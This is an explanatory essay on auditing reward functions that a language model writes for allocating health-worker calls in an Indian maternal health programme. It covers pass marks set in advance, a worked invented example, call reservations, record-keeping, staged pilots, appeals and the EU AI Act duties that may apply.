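Someone has to decide from the audit's tables whether to use the reward. This is easier to do honestly with pass marks, which are limits on the simulated results that the people responsible agree on before they see any results. In the invented population, neither R1 nor R2 meets the three pass marks set out below. The default reward meets them if the planner also reserves five of the 20 calls for women in A.

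### Why pass marks come first

An official who sees the results before choosing a measure can usually find one that makes a favoured reward look acceptable. R2's loss, for example, is 27% of the gain from calls but 3.3% of all engaged women, so a 20% limit would reject R2 on the first measure and accept it on the second.

The choice of groups matters as much. Under R2, the women in D lose all their calls, but highly educated women as a whole keep 10 of their 20. Setting a pass mark therefore requires specifying the measure, the groups and the baseline as well as the number.

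The official who gave the command should say how many more calls the favoured group ought to get, because that number defines "prioritise". Whoever is responsible for the whole programme should decide how much other women may lose, with advice from health workers and from women in the groups that could lose. Both should sign and date these figures. If a program will use a welfare function to choose among candidate rewards, they should also sign off on the choice of function.

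The auditor should sign the findings but should not set the thresholds for passing. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence and reporting the results to those concerned. The Decision-Language Model's selection step does not meet this definition because it is not independent: the same model writes the candidate rewards and chooses among them.

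Mökander and colleagues distinguish audits of the company that supplies a language model, of the model before its release, and of the applications built on it. Checking a reward is an application audit. The company and the model could pass the other two audits, and the model could still write R1. Their proposal leaves open who should carry out audits and how to make sure anyone acts on the findings, so the sign-off should name a person with the power to stop the reward from being used.

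### Three pass marks applied to the invented population

Suppose the people responsible agree on these marks for "prioritise low-income mothers", all measured against the default reward:

- Calls to low-income women rise by at least half, from 10 to 15 or more.
- The total gain falls by at most 20%, from 5.5 to no less than 4.4.
- None of the four groups that had calls before loses all of them.

| Rule | Calls to A, B, C, D | Low-income calls | Total gain | Result |
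|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 10 | 5.5 | Baseline |
| R1 (low income × 2) | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 10 | 5.5 | Fails on low-income calls |
| R2 (low income × 3) | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 4.0 (−27%) | Fails on total gain and on D's calls |
| Default, five calls reserved for A | 5, 10, 0, 5 | 15 | 4.75 (−14%) | Passes |

Weights between 2 and 3 do not help. The women within each group are identical, so all ten of D's calls move to A at once at 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the 30 women in A tie with the 40 in D, and a random draw gives A an average of 4.3 of the ten calls. Low-income women then get 14.3 calls on average, just short of 15.

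No other reward based only on income and education would pass either. Such a reward gives everyone in a group the same priority, so the planner serves whole groups in order until the calls run out. No order gives low-income women 15 calls while leaving some for D, and random draws between tied groups give them fewer than 15 on average.

Reserving calls avoids the problem because it sets the number of calls directly. The planner gives five calls to the highest-ranked women in A and the other 15 to the highest-ranked women overall. Each reserved call reduces the number of engaged people by 0.15, the difference between D's uplift and A's. Reserving five, six or seven calls meets all the marks, and reserving five gives the smallest reduction.

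The Decision-Language Model could not have generated a reservation, because it is prompted to write a line of reward code and a reservation is a rule for the planner. So an audit can show that the programme needs a constraint rather than a different weight.

The reservation also still works after the fall in A's uplift that makes R2 fail. A keeps its five calls whatever its uplift, and the total gain stays within the limit until that uplift falls below 0.03. Guaranteeing the calls is also the drawback, because health workers would keep phoning women in A even if the calls did nothing for them.

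The wording of the reservation also matters. Reserving "at least 15 calls for low-income women" gives the same result today as reserving "five calls for A". But if B grew to 20 women, B alone would fill the low-income quota and A would get no calls.

A weight works better when people within a group respond differently to calls. Suppose the 30 women in A had uplifts spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, with the same average as before. Raising the weight on low income would then move calls to A gradually, starting with the women who respond best. Under R1, A would get eight calls and D two, for a total gain of about 4.6, and all three marks would be passed. Under R2, D would still lose all its calls.

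In a real programme, the switch should fall somewhere between these cases. SAHELI treats everyone in a cluster alike, so calls could still move a whole cluster at a time.

In setting the marks, the signatories should also state how much uncertainty they will accept. The reservation's expected loss is 0.75 engaged people, and the limit is 1.1. With shared random numbers, it takes about 45 pairs of simulation runs for the gap between those figures to equal two standard errors. If the auditor tests many candidates, one may pass by luck, so the winner needs a second test with new random seeds.

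Sometimes no rule can meet all the marks. If the official had asked for calls to low-income women to double, those women would have needed all 20 calls, and D would have lost every call. The people who signed the marks then have to decide openly which one to relax. Until they do, the default reward stays in use.

### What to record

The record should let someone outside the programme repeat the audit and see where the decision came from.

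| Item | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|
| The command, with any clarification from the official | To check what the official meant before seeing results |
| The language model's exact version and the full prompt | To see whether an example in the prompt supplied the weights |
| All candidates, including rejected ones, with their rationales | To see how much the model's answers varied and what the programme turned down |
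| The final code and any reservation | To confirm that the planner is running what the auditor checked |
| The population data, planner settings, budget and random seeds | To reproduce the simulation |
| The outcome tables for the default and for every candidate | To see who was expected to gain and lose |
| The signed pass marks, the results and the decision | To know who accepted which losses, and when |

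A new command needs a new audit, even if only one word has changed. If the model rewrites the reward from the same command, that reward also needs a new audit, because the new code may differ from the old.

A change in the budget, the planner or the population requires a new simulation, though perhaps not a repeat of every check. For example, if the budget fell to ten calls and five remained reserved for A, B would get the other five. Low-income women would have the same ten calls as under the default, and the total gain would be 2.0 instead of 3.0. The rule that passed with 20 calls would fail on both low-income calls and total gain.

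### The researchers' own conditions

Behari and colleagues describe their system as a technology demonstration. Before any real use, they would require approval from ethics boards, followed by comprehensive field testing. They also call for tests in local Indian languages. They expect health experts to monitor the outcome tables, clarify ambiguous commands and intervene when a policy goes wrong.

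An official's command in Marathi might have no exact equivalent for "slightly", so the auditor should treat each translation as a separate command and compare the resulting weights. Experts who monitor only shares of engaged weeks could miss a loss like D's under R2, so they also need the number of calls to each group.

Behari and colleagues intend their system only for programmes that have separate, additional calls for underrepresented groups, but in their simulations, the generated reward controlled the whole budget.

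Suppose the default reward allocates the usual 20 calls in the invented population and the generated reward allocates five extra. R2 would give all five to A. Low-income women would then have 15 calls, the total gain would rise to 6.0, and no group would lose a call, so R2 would pass all three marks. R1 would give the extra calls to D and still fail.

The default reward could also allocate the extra calls. If it allocated all 25 calls, the total gain would be 6.75. But giving some women fewer of the new calls is easier to justify than taking away calls they would already have had.

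Behari and colleagues stress participatory design, consent and each woman's freedom to refuse a call. ARMMAN helped them choose commands that matched health experts' goals, but they do not report asking the women which groups should come first.

ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion. This protects women's privacy, but it means an audit cannot break down outcomes by either, and simulation cannot supply the missing data. A reward based on language or income could therefore shift calls away from a religious minority without anyone seeing it in the audit.

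### A staged pilot

Past ARMMAN trials tested the default reward, so a generated reward or a reservation would need its own pilot. A cautious programme could begin by having the planner produce two lists for a few weeks, one under the default and one under the new rule. Health workers would use only the default list, so nobody's calls would change. They could check the names that appear on only one list for wrong incomes, missing records and women who are obviously out of place.

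The next stage would randomly assign each woman to the default or the new rule. Each group needs its own budget of calls, because under a shared budget calls could shift from the comparison group to the new-rule group and make the new rule look better.

A pilot can confirm some pass marks much faster than others. It can show within weeks how many calls each group receives, but measuring whether those calls help takes longer. If a call raises the share of women in A who listen from 40% to 50%, the programme needs about 385 women in A who receive a call and another 385 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

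A programme that makes 300 calls a week and reserves a quarter of them for such women would take just over five weeks to make 385 reserved calls. It should randomly choose which of these women to call, so that those not called are a fair comparison.

The total gain is almost impossible to check with a pilot. With the same 40% baseline, the reservation lowers the share of engaged women in the whole population from 45.5% to 44.75%. Detecting that difference from one week's data would require about 69,000 women in each group, more than took part in any of the ARMMAN trials described earlier. Several weeks of data would reduce the number, but a small programme would still have to rely on the simulation for this mark and use the pilot only to rule out a much larger loss.

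The programme should decide in advance which results would make it return to the default reward. Reasonable triggers include a month in which low-income women get less than their agreed share of calls, or a group that stops getting any. The triggers should count completed calls, not scheduled ones. If the planner keeps producing the default list, health workers can switch back the same week. Switching back does not make up for calls a woman has already missed, such as one just before the birth, so it is better to expand the pilot slowly.

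Women also need a way to object. ARMMAN's missed-call service already helps a woman get a call, but an appeal should let her correct her record too, since a missing income figure can deny her the priority she was meant to have. Someone with authority over the rule should review the appeals by group, because many appeals from one group may reveal a fault the audit missed. The programme would have to explain all this in voice messages, as some of the women cannot read.

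### Which legal duties apply?

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including deciding who gets essential public benefits and services such as healthcare. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists a system that prioritises limited home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside this category, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A planner that ranks women for scarce calls prioritises them, so it could not rely on that exception.

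The guidance on this category is not final. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission presented draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 with no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, having a health worker approve each list would not take a system out of that class. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, reports that the draft allows regulators to treat several linked AI systems as one. A language model that writes rewards could then be classed as high-risk along with the planner that uses them.

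The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow tasks, but no listed system that profiles people can be exempt, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Using a woman's age, income and education to predict whether she will listen is very likely profiling. A provider that still considers its system exempt must document why before anyone uses it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties:

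| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for listed high-risk uses, now postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for listed uses, including essential public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in use before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new reward counts as a significant design change. A new reward leaves the planner's software unchanged but can change who gets each call, so a programme would be unwise to assume it doesn't count.

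The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they deploy it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. For listed uses, the duty now starts in December 2027. The Omnibus keeps the duty but lets organisations refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment, and it requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. An audit's outcome tables and pass marks would be useful evidence for such an assessment but would not replace it.

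The European Union also made it easier to look for bias that cannot be detected from ordinary records. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as religion, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A European programme with the same gap in its records as ARMMAN could use this rule, but would not have to. A pilot in Europe could begin before the provider puts the system on the market, but it would need a real-world testing plan under the Act.

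Non-profits are not automatically exempt from the duty to assess rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, links private providers of public services to tasks in the public interest, including healthcare and social services. But the duty applies only if the system is high-risk, and the relevant category concerns benefits and services that authorities grant or refuse.

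A European charity that paid for its own extra calls and gave every woman the same automated messages would probably fall outside it. A charity that rationed calls on behalf of a public health service would come much closer to falling within it. The answer might then depend on whether a call is an essential service, which is harder to argue for a call that encourages someone to keep listening than for home care.

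The Act almost certainly does not apply to ARMMAN's programme, because the programme serves women in India and the Act governs systems on the EU market or in use there. Indian law would apply instead, and ethics boards would have to approve the field test that Behari and colleagues call for.
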